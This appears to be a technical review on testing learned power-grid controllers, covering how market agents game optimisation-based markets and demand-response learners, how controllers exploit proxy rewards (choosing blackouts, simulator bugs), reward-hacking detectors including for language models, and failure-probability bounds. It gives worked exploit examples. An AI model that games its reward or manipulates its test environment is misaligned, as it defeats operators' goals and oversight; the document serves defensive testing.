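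The simulation used a rural medium-voltage grid with 97 buses. The grid operator had no equipment of its own to support the voltage, so it had to buy reactive power from generators. Every 15 minutes, an optimal power flow calculation chose the cheapest combination of offers that kept all voltages within 5% of nominal and all lines and transformers below 60% of their rated loading. If no combination met these limits, the simulation relaxed them step by step until one did.

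The agent had nine loads and nine generators at eight neighbouring buses near the end of one feeder. The loads made up 11.8% of the grid's load capacity, and the generators made up 4% of its generation capacity. The agent could move consumption forwards or backwards by up to about an hour and a half without changing the total. It could not control its generators, which offered reactive power under the same fixed formula as everyone else's. It observed the voltages at its own buses, the state of its own equipment, the time, and its own planned consumption and generation for the next step.

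The researchers trained 15 agents with different random seeds, for 200,000 steps each, and tested them on twelve weeks spread across the year. All 15 made more profit than the same equipment did under normal behaviour, by an average of 323%, and the most successful agent earned about €31,700. The agents' share of the market rose by about 39.5%. The table compares the number of violations, counting each affected bus, line or transformer once per quarter-hour.

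| Violation | Normal behaviour | Trained agents, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Line or transformer above the loading limit | 3 | 2,216 |
| Voltage too low | 0 | 3,103 |
| Voltage too high | 0 | 2 |

The agents repeatedly switched their loads to full power, which lowered the local voltage and increased the flow on the feeder. The limits were hard constraints in the optimisation, so it bought however much reactive power was required to meet them. Reactive power is most useful close to where the grid needs it, and the heavily loaded lines prevented more distant generators from supplying it, so only the agents' generators could help. When an agent raised its loads but the lines stayed below their limit, its profits didn't spike.

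These moments were especially lucrative because a generator earned €500 per hour multiplied by the square of its output in megavars. Doubling its output from 0.1 to 0.2 megavars raised its earnings from €5 to €20 an hour.

The agents exploited an optimisation-based market rule, and no learned controller was involved. The optimiser found the cheapest solution each time, as intended, which made its response predictable. A learned controller that copied the optimiser exactly would have the same weakness. The researchers suggest that softer limits, which the optimiser could exceed for a penalty, and a less heavily loaded grid might remove the weakness, but they tested neither.

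The size of the effect depends on some unrealistic assumptions. The researchers tripled every load in the grid to make violations possible, and they counted a line as overloaded above 60% loading, a level that real lines can carry safely. The profit calculation ignored hourly differences in electricity prices, which could make moving consumption more expensive. The agents also trained on the operator's simulation, which a real participant would not have. The experiment shows that the strategy exists and that an agent with only local measurements can carry it out, but not that a real company could have discovered it.

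The test's result depended on the learning algorithm. The 15 successful agents all used TD3. When the researchers repeated the procedure with another algorithm, ACKTR, the results did not differ significantly from normal behaviour, so a tester who had tried only ACKTR would have reported that the market was safe. A gaming test therefore needs several algorithms as well as several seeds.

### Starting from known cases

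An agent that starts with no knowledge may spend most of its training on strategies that any trader would dismiss. *Learning new attack vectors from misuse cases with deep reinforcement learning* (2023) proposes starting from misuse cases, which are structured descriptions of unwanted behaviour. Experts record who is involved, each party's goals and steps, and the worst outcome. Software turns parts of this description into a simulated experiment. A scripted agent can reproduce the known behaviour, and learning agents can imitate it and look for variations.

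One of its two examples is close to inc-dec gaming. When a grid operator forecasts an overload, it offers to pay customers, through a local market, to reduce their consumption. A group of customers can create the overload themselves, for instance by charging electric cars that don't need charging, and then get paid to stop. The operator can't tell this from genuine demand because the customers are using their own equipment in the usual way.

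The paper describes this market case but reports experiments only for the other case, voltage control. In those experiments, the researchers compared a scripted strategy with three learning agents. One agent largely copied the script, while another reached consistently high rewards with a different strategy. This suggests that starting from a known case does not necessarily limit the search to that case. The paper leaves a full comparison with agents that start from scratch to future work, so it does not establish how much training time the approach saves.

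The reward in that experiment was designed to encourage the known strategy. In a gaming test this would be a mistake, because an agent rewarded for causing an overload would cause one even if it lost money. A misuse case should shape only the agent's starting point and the equipment it controls, and the agent's reward should still be profit.

### Training against a learned copy of the market

Searching for gaming strategies takes a lot of computation because the simulator has to clear the market at every training step. Wolgast and Nieße replaced the optimal power flow calculation that clears the market with a neural network trained to imitate it. They trained 10 to 40 agents at once, each operating one generator, to bid in a simulated energy market on a 372-bus grid. The neural network cut the time for 100,000 training steps from 73.5 hours to 7.5 with 10 agents, and from 144 hours to about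 35 with 40 agents.

The cost of the copy's dispatch differed from the optimiser's by 27% to 46% on average, depending on the run. To see how much this error mattered, the researchers measured each agent's regret, which is the highest profit it could have made, given the other agents' bids, minus the profit it did make. For example, an agent that earns €80 an hour when its best bid would have earned €100 has a regret of €20. They found the best bid by trying many and clearing the market with the real optimiser each time.

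After full training, regret was higher for agents trained on the copy than for those trained on the optimiser, whatever the number of agents. Across 40 runs, regret also tended to be higher when the copy was less accurate (correlation 0.67). Wolgast and Nieße say the agents learned less well because the copy sometimes gives them the wrong signals and because they can sometimes exploit its errors.

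The network here was a training aid, not a grid controller. But a deployed controller that imitates an optimiser is the same kind of program, and participants could exploit its errors in the same way. If it regularly bought 10 MW too much from one plant under certain conditions, the plant's owner could profit by creating those conditions.

An agent trained on a copy of the market to save time may find a strategy that is profitable only against the copy, or miss one that works against the real market. This copy learned the grid's limits as penalties, whereas the real optimiser treats them as absolute, and the paper notes that its agents therefore couldn't exploit absolute limits. The 2021 agents made their money from such limits, so training on a copy of this kind could have missed their strategy. The tester should rerun every promising strategy on the system that will be deployed, and do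 at least some of the training there too.

Regret is also useful for judging the test. If an agent found no harmful strategy but has a high regret, its training was incomplete, and the result is weak evidence that no such strategy exists. A low regret means the agent is close to the best it can do, at least among the strategies the tester checked. In this experiment each agent chose only one number, its bid, so regret was simple to check. Checking it would be much harder for an agent that plans a day of consumption at nine sites.

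Training many participants together can also change the test result. These agents undercut each other until their bids settled slightly above their costs. In the 2021 experiment, only one participant could adapt. Adaptive competitors might have taken some of its profit, or they might have learned the same strategy and made the violations worse. It makes sense to test with one adaptive participant first, then with several.

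### Controllers that keep learning from customers

If a controller continues to learn after deployment, participants can also influence what it learns. Demand response pays customers to use less electricity when the grid is under strain. An aggregator, a company that combines many small customers, has to offer them enough to get the reduction it promised the grid operator, but not so much that it loses money.

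Acharya, Dvorkin and Karri (2021), in *Causative Cyberattacks on Online Learning-based Automated Demand Response Systems*, simulated an aggregator that learns from each event how customers respond to price. Its model of a customer is

x = aλ + b,

where λ is the payment per kilowatt-hour (kWh), x is the reduction in kilowatts (kW), and the aggregator estimates a and b. After each event, it compares the predicted reduction with the actual one and adjusts both estimates to shrink the difference. It then uses them to set the next payment.

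Customers can take advantage of this by appearing less responsive than they are. Suppose a group of customers reduces consumption by 500 kW for every dollar offered per kWh, so $2 per kWh yields a 1,000 kW reduction. If the aggregator instead estimates their response at 475 kW, 5% lower, it will offer 1,000/475 = $2.11 per kWh for the same reduction. For a one-hour event, the total payment rises from $2,000 to about $2,105.

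The simulation used the same 5% shift as its target and modelled 50 customers on data from a New York University building that took part in a real demand-response programme. About 30% of them, chosen for their influence on the estimates, could move the aggregator to the false value within 65 events. The total reduction still matched what the aggregator had promised, so a check on the delivered total would not have raised suspicion. A tester should therefore also track the learned estimates against the customers' true responses, which are known in a simulation.

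This is good evidence that customers can steer the learner, but weaker evidence that they would profit from doing so. Acharya and colleagues optimised the customers' responses to reach the false estimate, not to maximise profit. Customers who hold back their response early give up some income, and a programme that calls ten events a year would take six and a half years to reach 65 events. About 15 customers would also have to cooperate. A gaming test would reward the agent for profit over the whole period, including the early losses, and would start with a single customer.

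Fixed payments would remove the problem, because the aggregator would have nothing to learn from the responses. Acharya and colleagues note that variable payments give both sides a greater economic advantage, which is why most programmes use them. The test result can help an operator decide whether that advantage is worth the risk.

Another target is the customer baseline, the estimate of what a customer would have used without the event. The programme pays for the difference between the baseline and actual consumption. Suppose the baseline is the customer's average consumption at the same hour over the previous ten days. A customer who normally uses 100 kW cuts to 90 kW during a one-hour event and is paid for 10 kWh. If the customer had run extra equipment and used 120 kW at that hour on each of the ten days, it would be paid for 30 kWh.

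The extra consumption is 20 kWh a day, or 200 kWh in all, which costs $30 at $0.15 per kWh. At a payment of $1.50 per kWh, the 20 kWh of false reduction earns $30, so the customer breaks even on one event and profits if a second event uses the same baseline. A machine-learned baseline can be gamed in the same way if it relies on recent consumption. The tester can give an agent control of the customer's equipment and vary how many days the baseline covers, how often events occur and how much warning customers get. The tester should also record how the extra consumption affects the grid, because it falls in the hours when events are most likely.

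### Why retraining can make gaming worse

Retraining the controller on recent data can reward gaming, because the data include the gaming and the controller may learn to treat it as normal. In the inc-dec example, suppose that the operator at first turns the plant down half the time, which gives an expected profit of 30 × 0.5 − 10 = €5 per MWh. In the records, the plant often has 100 MW scheduled and accepts a reduction at a low price. A controller retrained on them might turn the plant down nine times out of ten, which would raise the expected profit to €17 per MWh.

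In other cases retraining does help, but slowly. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), which is about lending and welfare payments rather than power grids, simulates a decision rule that predicts something about people from three kinds of behaviour and rewards people whose predicted value is high. The first behaviour was the best predictor but also the easiest to change, and some people were ten times better at changing their behaviour than others. The table shows the average squared error of each rule before and after people respond to it.

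| Rule | Error if nobody games | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 3.28 | 626 |
| Retrained twice | 12.86 | 8.4 |
| Retrained three times | 9.34 | 4.4 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 9.21 | 1.96 |
| Manipulation-proof rule | 9.16 | 1.94 |

The researchers chose these conditions to show how standard methods can fail, so the huge errors in the first rows are not typical, but the pattern is still informative. The first rule looked almost perfect on ungamed data, and each retraining needed a full round in which people discovered the new rule and adapted to it. The retrained rules in the table used data from all earlier rounds. When each retraining used only the latest round, the rule never settled and kept switching between relying heavily on the first behaviour and hardly using it.

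A tester can train a market participant against a frozen grid controller, retrain the controller on the resulting data, and repeat the cycle. The report should show the participant's profit and the number of violations after every round, because the results of just two rounds could be unusually good by chance. If the number of violations rises and falls from round to round, regular retraining is no protection, and the tester should use the worst round as the result.

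### Rules that allow for gaming in advance

The last row of the table comes from a method that predicts how people will respond before it sets the rule. It assumes that changing a behaviour by m costs a person ½cm², where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. If the rule pays β per unit, the person gains βm − ½cm², which is greatest at m = β/c. If β = 2, people would change a behaviour with c = 4 by 0.5 and one with c = 32 by about 0.06.

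The method then chooses the payments that give the smallest error after these shifts, whereas ordinary regression minimises the error before them. It therefore gives less weight to behaviour that is easy to change. If everyone shifted by the same amount, the rule could subtract that amount. The predictions get worse because some people are better at gaming than others, so a high value may reflect either the trait the rule is meant to detect or skill at gaming.

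Björkegren and colleagues tested the method in Kenya with 1,557 people who installed an app that recorded their phone use. They first paid participants to change single behaviours, such as the number of texts sent, to measure how hard each was to change. People changed their outgoing messages more easily than their incoming ones, and texts more easily than calls. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for instance, high earners.

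The manipulation-proof rules classified people more accurately than the standard ones. Telling participants how the rule worked reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for the manipulation-proof ones. But the predictions for some traits were weak even before anyone had a reason to game the rules. For example, phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income.

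When nobody gamed in the simulation, the manipulation-proof rule had an error of 9.16, against 0.27 for ordinary regression, so using it makes sense only if gaming is likely. The rule also requires knowing what it costs people to change their behaviour, which took months of paid experiments in Kenya. When the simulation assumed costs that were double the true ones and ignored links between behaviours, the error after people responded rose from 1.94 to 10.8, still far lower than with ordinary regression.

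The method would be harder to apply to a grid controller because it assumes that changing a behaviour doesn't change the quantity the rule predicts, just as sending more texts doesn't make anyone richer. When a participant switches on its loads, however, the voltage falls and the grid needs more reactive power. The controller would have to respond even if it could detect that the participant had caused the problem on purpose.

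The costs of changing behaviour are still worth measuring. Changing a bid costs almost nothing, while shifting a factory's consumption by several hours may cost a great deal. A tester can repeat the gaming test with different amounts of flexible load, and different costs for moving it, to find when gaming becomes profitable. If the largest customer on a feeder controls 5% of the load and gaming takes only 3%, that customer could already do it alone. If gaming takes 30%, the operator mainly has to worry about customers acting together.

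## Testing whether the controller exploits its reward

A controller can score well without doing its job, even if no market participant tries to game it. Training maximises a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the true objective, which is what the grid operator wants. Reward exploitation, which much of the AI literature calls reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward in ways that don't serve the true objective or that harm it. It requires no intent, because training reinforces whatever actions raise the proxy reward, and it looks like success on the training curve.

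### When a proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward under policy π, and J₂(π) the expected total of the proxy. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

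Policy π scores higher on the proxy reward, but π′ is better for the operator. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and increasing the proxy reward cannot lower the true reward.

Hackable pairs are hard to avoid. Suppose a tester scores three controllers from 0 to 100:

| Controller | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 20 | 60 |
| Best | 100 | 100 |

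Both rewards rank the three controllers in the same order. A fourth policy chooses at random at the start of each run, acting like the best controller with probability 0.4 and like the worst otherwise. It averages 40 on both rewards. The proxy ranks the middle controller above this mixture, by 60 to 40, but the true reward ranks the mixture higher, by 40 to 20, so the rewards are hackable once this policy is included.

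Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward doesn't change this. On a finite set of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. A tester who compares ten finished controllers may therefore find that the proxy ranks them correctly, but that finding applies only to those ten.

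The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A hackable reward can still produce a good controller if training never reaches the harmful policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This definition suits grid testing because the operator's current rules can serve as the reference. However, the tester has only the best policy that training found, which may not maximise the proxy.

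### Rewards that value the wrong thing

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), a case study with a mobile robot, attributes reward exploitation either to a reward that differs from what the designer intended or to a bug or simplification in the simulator. The tester has to find out which is at fault to know whether to change the reward or improve the simulator.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) divides mistakes in the reward into three types. The table pairs the paper's traffic examples with possible grid counterparts.

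| Mistake | In road traffic | On a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right quantities with the wrong importance | Too small a penalty for acceleration, which causes emissions | Too small a penalty for voltage violations |
| Ontological: a different quantity for the same concept | Average speed instead of journey time | Average line loading instead of N-1 security |
| Scope: only part of the system counts | Speed on highways but not on local streets | Voltage at metered buses only |

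Misweighting is easy to reproduce with numbers. Suppose a voltage controller's reward is

−(losses in MW) − w × (number of buses outside the voltage band).

Raising the voltage often reduces losses, because delivering the same power takes less current. At one setting, the grid loses 2.0 MW and every bus is within the band. At a higher setting, it loses 1.4 MW but three buses exceed the upper limit. With w = 0.1, the rewards are −2.0 and −1.7, so training favours the violation. Any w above 0.2 gives the first setting the higher reward, but on a day when higher voltages save more energy, 0.2 may be too low.

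*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) notes that an excessive weight can make the controller too cautious and restrict what it tries in training, while a small weight can leave persistent violations.

In one task from *PowerZooJax* (2026), a power-system benchmark, the reward is the negative of the network losses, and a separate cost counts the buses outside the voltage band in each half-hour. Keeping them separate makes a trade-off between losses and voltage violations visible. The task also involves curtailing or shifting flexible loads. Losses usually fall when customers receive less electricity, so a tester should also log undelivered energy.

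### When causing a blackout pays

A reward can make a blackout the highest-scoring outcome. Suppose the controller loses 1 point at each remaining step, perhaps because of an overload it can't clear, and 500 steps remain. A blackout ends the run with a penalty of 100 points. The controller would then score −500 by keeping the grid running and −100 by causing a blackout, and the training curve would show the blackout as an improvement of 400 points.

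*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works will end the run if every reward is negative and bounded and some action is certain to end it without further penalty. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found that ending the run early became a false optimum for a controller that had to hold a simulated pendulum upright. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* warns that a grid controller could likewise learn to crash the grid early to avoid further negative rewards, and uses a mostly positive reward to prevent this.

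The discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, can determine whether a blackout gives the controller a higher return than keeping the grid running. With γ = 0.99, the 500 step penalties in the example add up to 99.3, just under the blackout penalty, so keeping the grid running is slightly better. With γ = 0.995, they add up to 184, and the blackout again gives the higher return. A developer who raised γ to encourage long-term planning could create this incentive by accident.

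*Gym-ANM* (2021), a simulator for distribution grids, sets the penalty for a collapse high enough that the controller can't gain by collapsing the grid to avoid later penalties. It limits the reward at each step to between −r and r, and sets the collapse penalty to r/(1 − γ), the largest discounted penalty that an endless series of bad steps could add up to. With r = 1 and γ = 0.995, the collapse penalty is 200. However, once the reward reaches −r, worse violations don't lower it further, so the controller gains nothing by stopping a severe overload from getting worse.

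*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* uses a competition reward that avoids the problem differently. For each step the grid survives, the controller receives C − c, the blackout cost minus the operating cost. Because c is normally below C, each extra step increases the total reward, and ending the run early reduces it.

However, a blackout near the end of a run lowers the total reward only slightly under this rule. Suppose C is 100 and a run lasts 864 steps, or three days. Controller A has an operating cost of 5 per step and completes the run, so it scores 864 × 95 = 82,080. Controller B has an operating cost of 2.5 per step but blacks out the grid after 844 steps, so it scores 844 × 97.5 = 82,290. B scores higher even though it caused a blackout 100 minutes before the end. The 2019 competition's rule, which gave no score for a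 scenario that ended in game over, removes this trade-off. But entrants in the L2RPN competitions could design their own training rewards, as Marot and colleagues note, so the tester has to examine the training reward as well as the score.

The competition reward also omits much of what an operator cares about, including the size of a blackout, lines that are briefly overloaded and then recover, N-1 readiness, and wear from frequent switching.

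Designers sometimes have to add reward terms for such things. *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (2021) describes a controller first trained with a reward of +1 for each step survived and −1 for a failure. After 5,000 training runs on the 14-bus grid, it couldn't operate the grid for more than 50 steps. The paper partly attributes this to the reward, which gave the controller no signal to keep line flows below a threshold. Zetto and colleagues' controller did well with a plain survival reward, but it used search to plan ahead.

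Each term added to the reward can create a new loophole. One reward in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues depends only on the highest line loading, ρ. It is 2 − ρ if ρ is below 0.95, and 2 − 2ρ otherwise, so a grid gets −0.4 whether it has one line at 120% or ten. The reward is also negative whenever a line is overloaded, which brings back the incentive to end the run unless the designer adds a large enough penalty for game over.

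### When the simulator pays for the impossible

A controller can exploit even a sensible reward if the simulator allows something physically impossible. Suppose a battery holds 2 MWh and the controller commands it to sell 5 MWh over the next hour at €80 per MWh. The battery can deliver only €160 worth of energy. If the program calculates revenue from the command rather than the energy delivered, it credits the controller with €400, and the controller learns to sell energy that doesn't exist.

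*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) reduces infeasible battery actions to what the battery can do and deducts a penalty for the excess. In the example, the 3 MWh of excess earns €240, so the false request would still be profitable with any penalty below €80 per MWh. Paying only for delivered energy removes the problem without a penalty.

Bugs in widely used software could have similar effects. Safety CLI's copy of the Grid2Op change log lists a fixed bug that stopped the program from calling the reward function when a run ended. The program would never have applied a blackout penalty inside that function, so the penalty in the earlier example would have been 0 instead of 100. Another fixed bug made the simulator and its look-ahead function apply waiting times differently, which could mislead a controller that simulates actions before choosing one.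 Neither entry mentions a controller that exploited the bug.

Checks on the simulator can also be faulty. Kirchhoff's current law requires the current entering a bus to equal the current leaving it, so a violation is a sign that the simulator is wrong. According to RTE France's *Releases* page, Grid2Op's Kirchhoff check gave incorrect results when some elements were disconnected, a situation that topology controllers create. The release that fixed this check also fixed a test that had missed most cases in which the power-flow calculation failed to reach a solution.

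Documented cases of agents exploiting simulators come from other fields. Pan and colleagues trained agents to play the Atari game Riverraid, rewarding them for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from the work of over 100 researchers, including cases where systems broke constraints that their developers had thought were secure. These are anecdotes, so they show that such exploits occur but not how often.

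*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested the effect by building a sensor fault into a simulated walking robot. When the robot moved fast and hit the ground hard enough, the faulty reading added a bonus of ten times the contact force to its reward. A controller trained with the bonus did worse at the intended task than one trained without it.

### Why a larger controller needs a new test

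The 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on when exploitation appears. They wrote nine proxy rewards across four simulated tasks, and each proxy differed from the true reward in a known way. They then trained neural networks on each proxy, varying the number of parameters by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, and measured both the proxy and true rewards.

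| Task | What the proxy gets wrong | True reward falls with size? | Abrupt change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 policy | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
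| COVID-19 policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them, the controller's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, which raised the proxy and lowered the true reward. In the highway task, for example, the network controlled a few cars joining a busy road, and its proxy was the average speed of all vehicles. Smaller networks merged the cars, which slowed the traffic slightly, while larger ones kept them stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the average journey took longer because the stopped cars never arrived.

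A tester who examined only the smaller networks would have seen good behavior under both rewards and no trend that predicted the change. The smaller networks hadn't found the higher-reward strategy, so their good behavior didn't show that the reward was safe. A grid controller that passes with 10,000 parameters therefore needs a new test if the developer retrains it with a million.

Changes other than a larger network can also lower the true reward. In Riverraid, larger networks did not reduce it, but longer training on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement eventually did. In the traffic task, finer control of the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. More frequent testing of the population had a similar but smaller effect in the COVID-19 task. On a grid, the equivalent changes would be a longer training run, smaller redispatch steps and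 extra measurements. The last two might look like harmless upgrades, and the reward might not change enough to prompt a closer look.

A high correlation between the two rewards is not a reliable safeguard either. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 runs per network and found exploitation even where the correlation was clearly positive. The correlation was usually higher early in training than at the end, so a developer who validates the reward on an early version of the controller is checking it when it is most likely to look good.

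These experiments show that abrupt exploitation is possible, but not how common it is. The researchers chose proxies with known errors, and four of the nine did no harm as the networks grew. None of the tasks involved a power grid.

### Evidence from power grids

Well-documented cases of reward exploitation in grid or building control are hard to find. The grid studies cited here warn about it, use rewards chosen to prevent it, or fix simulator bugs that could cause it. None measures a controller that raised its reward while making results worse for the operator. Most of the measured evidence comes from games, simulated robots, traffic and language models.

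The lack of known cases is weak evidence that grid controllers don't exploit their rewards, because many studies report only the reward and the number of steps survived. If a controller kept the grid running by switching a breaker hundreds of times a day, readers couldn't tell from either number.

### Four checks for exploitation

The first check is to log physical measures that the reward leaves out. For a topology controller, these could include the number of switching operations, the time each line spends above its limit, the highest voltage and the number of outages that would cause an overload. For redispatch, the tester could add undelivered energy and curtailed wind output. Before seeing any results, the tester should choose the measures with the operator's staff, who know what would be unacceptable in a control room.

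Next, the tester trains the controller harder than the developer did, for instance with three and ten times as many training steps and with larger networks. The tester saves versions frequently, which helps to locate abrupt changes, and plots the reward alongside the physical measures. If the reward rises while a physical measure gets worse, the versions before and after the change form a hackable pair in Skalse's sense. The change should be larger than the usual variation between random seeds, since small differences may be noise.

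The tester then replays the recorded actions from the suspicious runs in a second simulator, written independently of the first, and compares flows, voltages and energy balances. Replacing only Grid2Op's power-flow solver isn't enough, because its reward code and rule checks would stay the same. If the physical results differ, one of the simulators is probably wrong. If they agree and the controller still did something harmful for a high reward, the reward is at fault. One reason to run hardware trials later is that both simulators can make the same simplification, such as leaving out voltage.

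Finally, an engineer reads the highest-scoring runs step by step. If 2% of runs contain an exploit, a random sample of 20 has only a 33% chance of including one. The 20 highest-scoring runs are much more likely to include one if the exploit adds a lot of reward. Runs with an exploit that adds only a little may rank too low to be among them, so the engineer should also read runs in which the reward is high but a physical measure is poor.

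Opponents trained to test the controller need the same checks. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* warns that a learning test agent may collect small intermediate rewards repeatedly, or end the test early for a final reward, instead of finding the intended failures. For example, an opponent that earns a point for every overloaded line at each step might keep the grid running with mild overloads all day and never cause the blackout the tester wanted to find.

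### How reliable automatic detectors are

Reviewing runs by hand takes time, so researchers have tried to automate it. Pan and colleagues compared each controller with a trusted one, whose behaviour humans had judged acceptable. At regular intervals, their detectors measured how much the two controllers' choices would differ in the same situation. They reported the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad controller gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, and is 50% for guessing. The three detectors reached 88% to 89% on their best tasks, but each fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. An unusual action can also be a good one, and a learned controller is useful largely because it finds actions that the trusted one misses.

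*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combined six detectors and tested them on games, simulated robots and navigation tasks. Experts labelled 2,156 runs and found exploitation in 21.3% of them. The detectors flagged 81.7% of the runs with exploitation, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

These figures imply a false-positive rate of 6%. Out of 1,000 runs, 213 would contain exploitation, and the detectors would find 174 of them while raising about 48 false alarms among the 787 runs without exploitation. If only 1% of runs contained exploitation, the same detectors would find about eight of the ten exploitative runs and raise 60 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

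Two of the most useful detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, so they work only if the tester can measure the true objective. In that case, the tester can look for a poor result directly. The paper also gives two different AUROCs for overall performance, 0.808 in one place and 0.863 in another.

Newer work mostly concerns language models. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether six low-cost language models could identify reward hacking in records of other models' work. False-positive rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%. For the four strongest models with results on every data source, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on the two sources with long sequences of tool use than on the others. A month of grid operation is more like those long sequences than like a single answer. Most models also had low accuracy on cases in which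 the system had manipulated its test environment, though there were at most 43 such cases. A grid tester using such a detector would have to convert measurements and switching actions into text, and the published error rates might not apply.

Held-out tests can miss exploitation too. *EvilGenie* (2025) evaluated coding systems with both visible and hidden tests. The hidden tests were meant to catch programs written only to pass the visible ones, but some programs passed both without properly solving the problem. A grid controller could likewise do well on every physical measure the tester logged and still behave badly in ways those measures don't capture.

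A tester can measure how well the whole procedure works by planting a flaw. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with language models, using six training runs with a known bias in the reward. It records when exploitation began in each run and hides this information from the detectors. For a grid, one person could alter the simulator so that a certain switching action falsely reduces the recorded losses, then train a controller until it exploits the flaw. A second person, who doesn't know what the flaw is, applies the four checks. If the checks miss the planted flaw, they could also miss one that nobody planted. The second person should also examine some controllers trained without a planted flaw, to measure how often the checks raise false alarms.

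## Estimating how often the controller will fail

Whether to deploy a controller depends on how often it fails as well as on the worst it can do. A blackout that takes three simultaneous faults on the coldest night of the decade is a different problem from one that can happen on any hot afternoon with a line out for repair. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) argues that safe deployment of AI agents likewise depends on how often catastrophic events might occur, rather than on whether they can.

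The methods come mostly from aviation, robotics and self-driving cars, where engineers call them black-box safety validation. They run the whole system in a simulator, without looking inside it, and check whether it breaks a stated safety rule. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Trained opponents do the first task, but the other two also require a model of how likely each disturbance is, such as how often lines fail and how large forecast errors are. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) covers failure search, probability estimation and formal methods.

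### What a clean test proves

Suppose each run ends in failure with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all finish without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest failure probability that is still compatible with a clean test, the tester looks for the r at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a controller completes n independent test runs without failing, then with 95% confidence its failure probability per run is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, Baidu's controller completed all ten of its three-day runs without outages, so its failure probability could still be up to 26% per run. A controller that completed all 24 week-long scenarios of the 2020 competition could still fail in up to 12% of weeks, and at that rate its chance of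 getting through a year without a blackout would be about 0.15%.

Showing that the probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean runs. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,740 runs in total to support the same claim. Corso and colleagues give a different bound for clean runs, based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. With that bound, the same claim would take 1.84 million runs.

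Power engineers often use a standard of one day with lost load in ten years, or a probability of 0.00027 per day. Supporting a claim that a controller meets this standard takes about 11,000 simulated days, or 30 years, without a failure. People sometimes claim far more from a record without failures. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) describes a broadcast in which someone called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints in Canada "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure at the site.

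The 95% refers to the test procedure. A controller whose failure probability is above the bound would pass less than one time in 20. But if a developer submits 20 such controllers, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. A tester who picks the version that had no failures therefore has to test it again on new scenarios before quoting a bound.

Runs without a failure give only an upper limit on the failure rate. Estimating a failure rate r to within 10% takes about 400/r runs, enough to produce 400 failures, according to *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (Iyanda and Arief, 2026). At the standard of one day in ten years, that is about 1.5 million simulated days, or 50 days of computing if each five-minute step takes a hundredth of a second to simulate.

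### Drawing dangerous scenarios more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. The tester draws dangerous scenarios more often than they really occur, then gives each one less weight in the result. If p(x) is the true probability of scenario x, and q(x) is the probability with which the tester draws it, the estimate from N runs is

r̂ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't.

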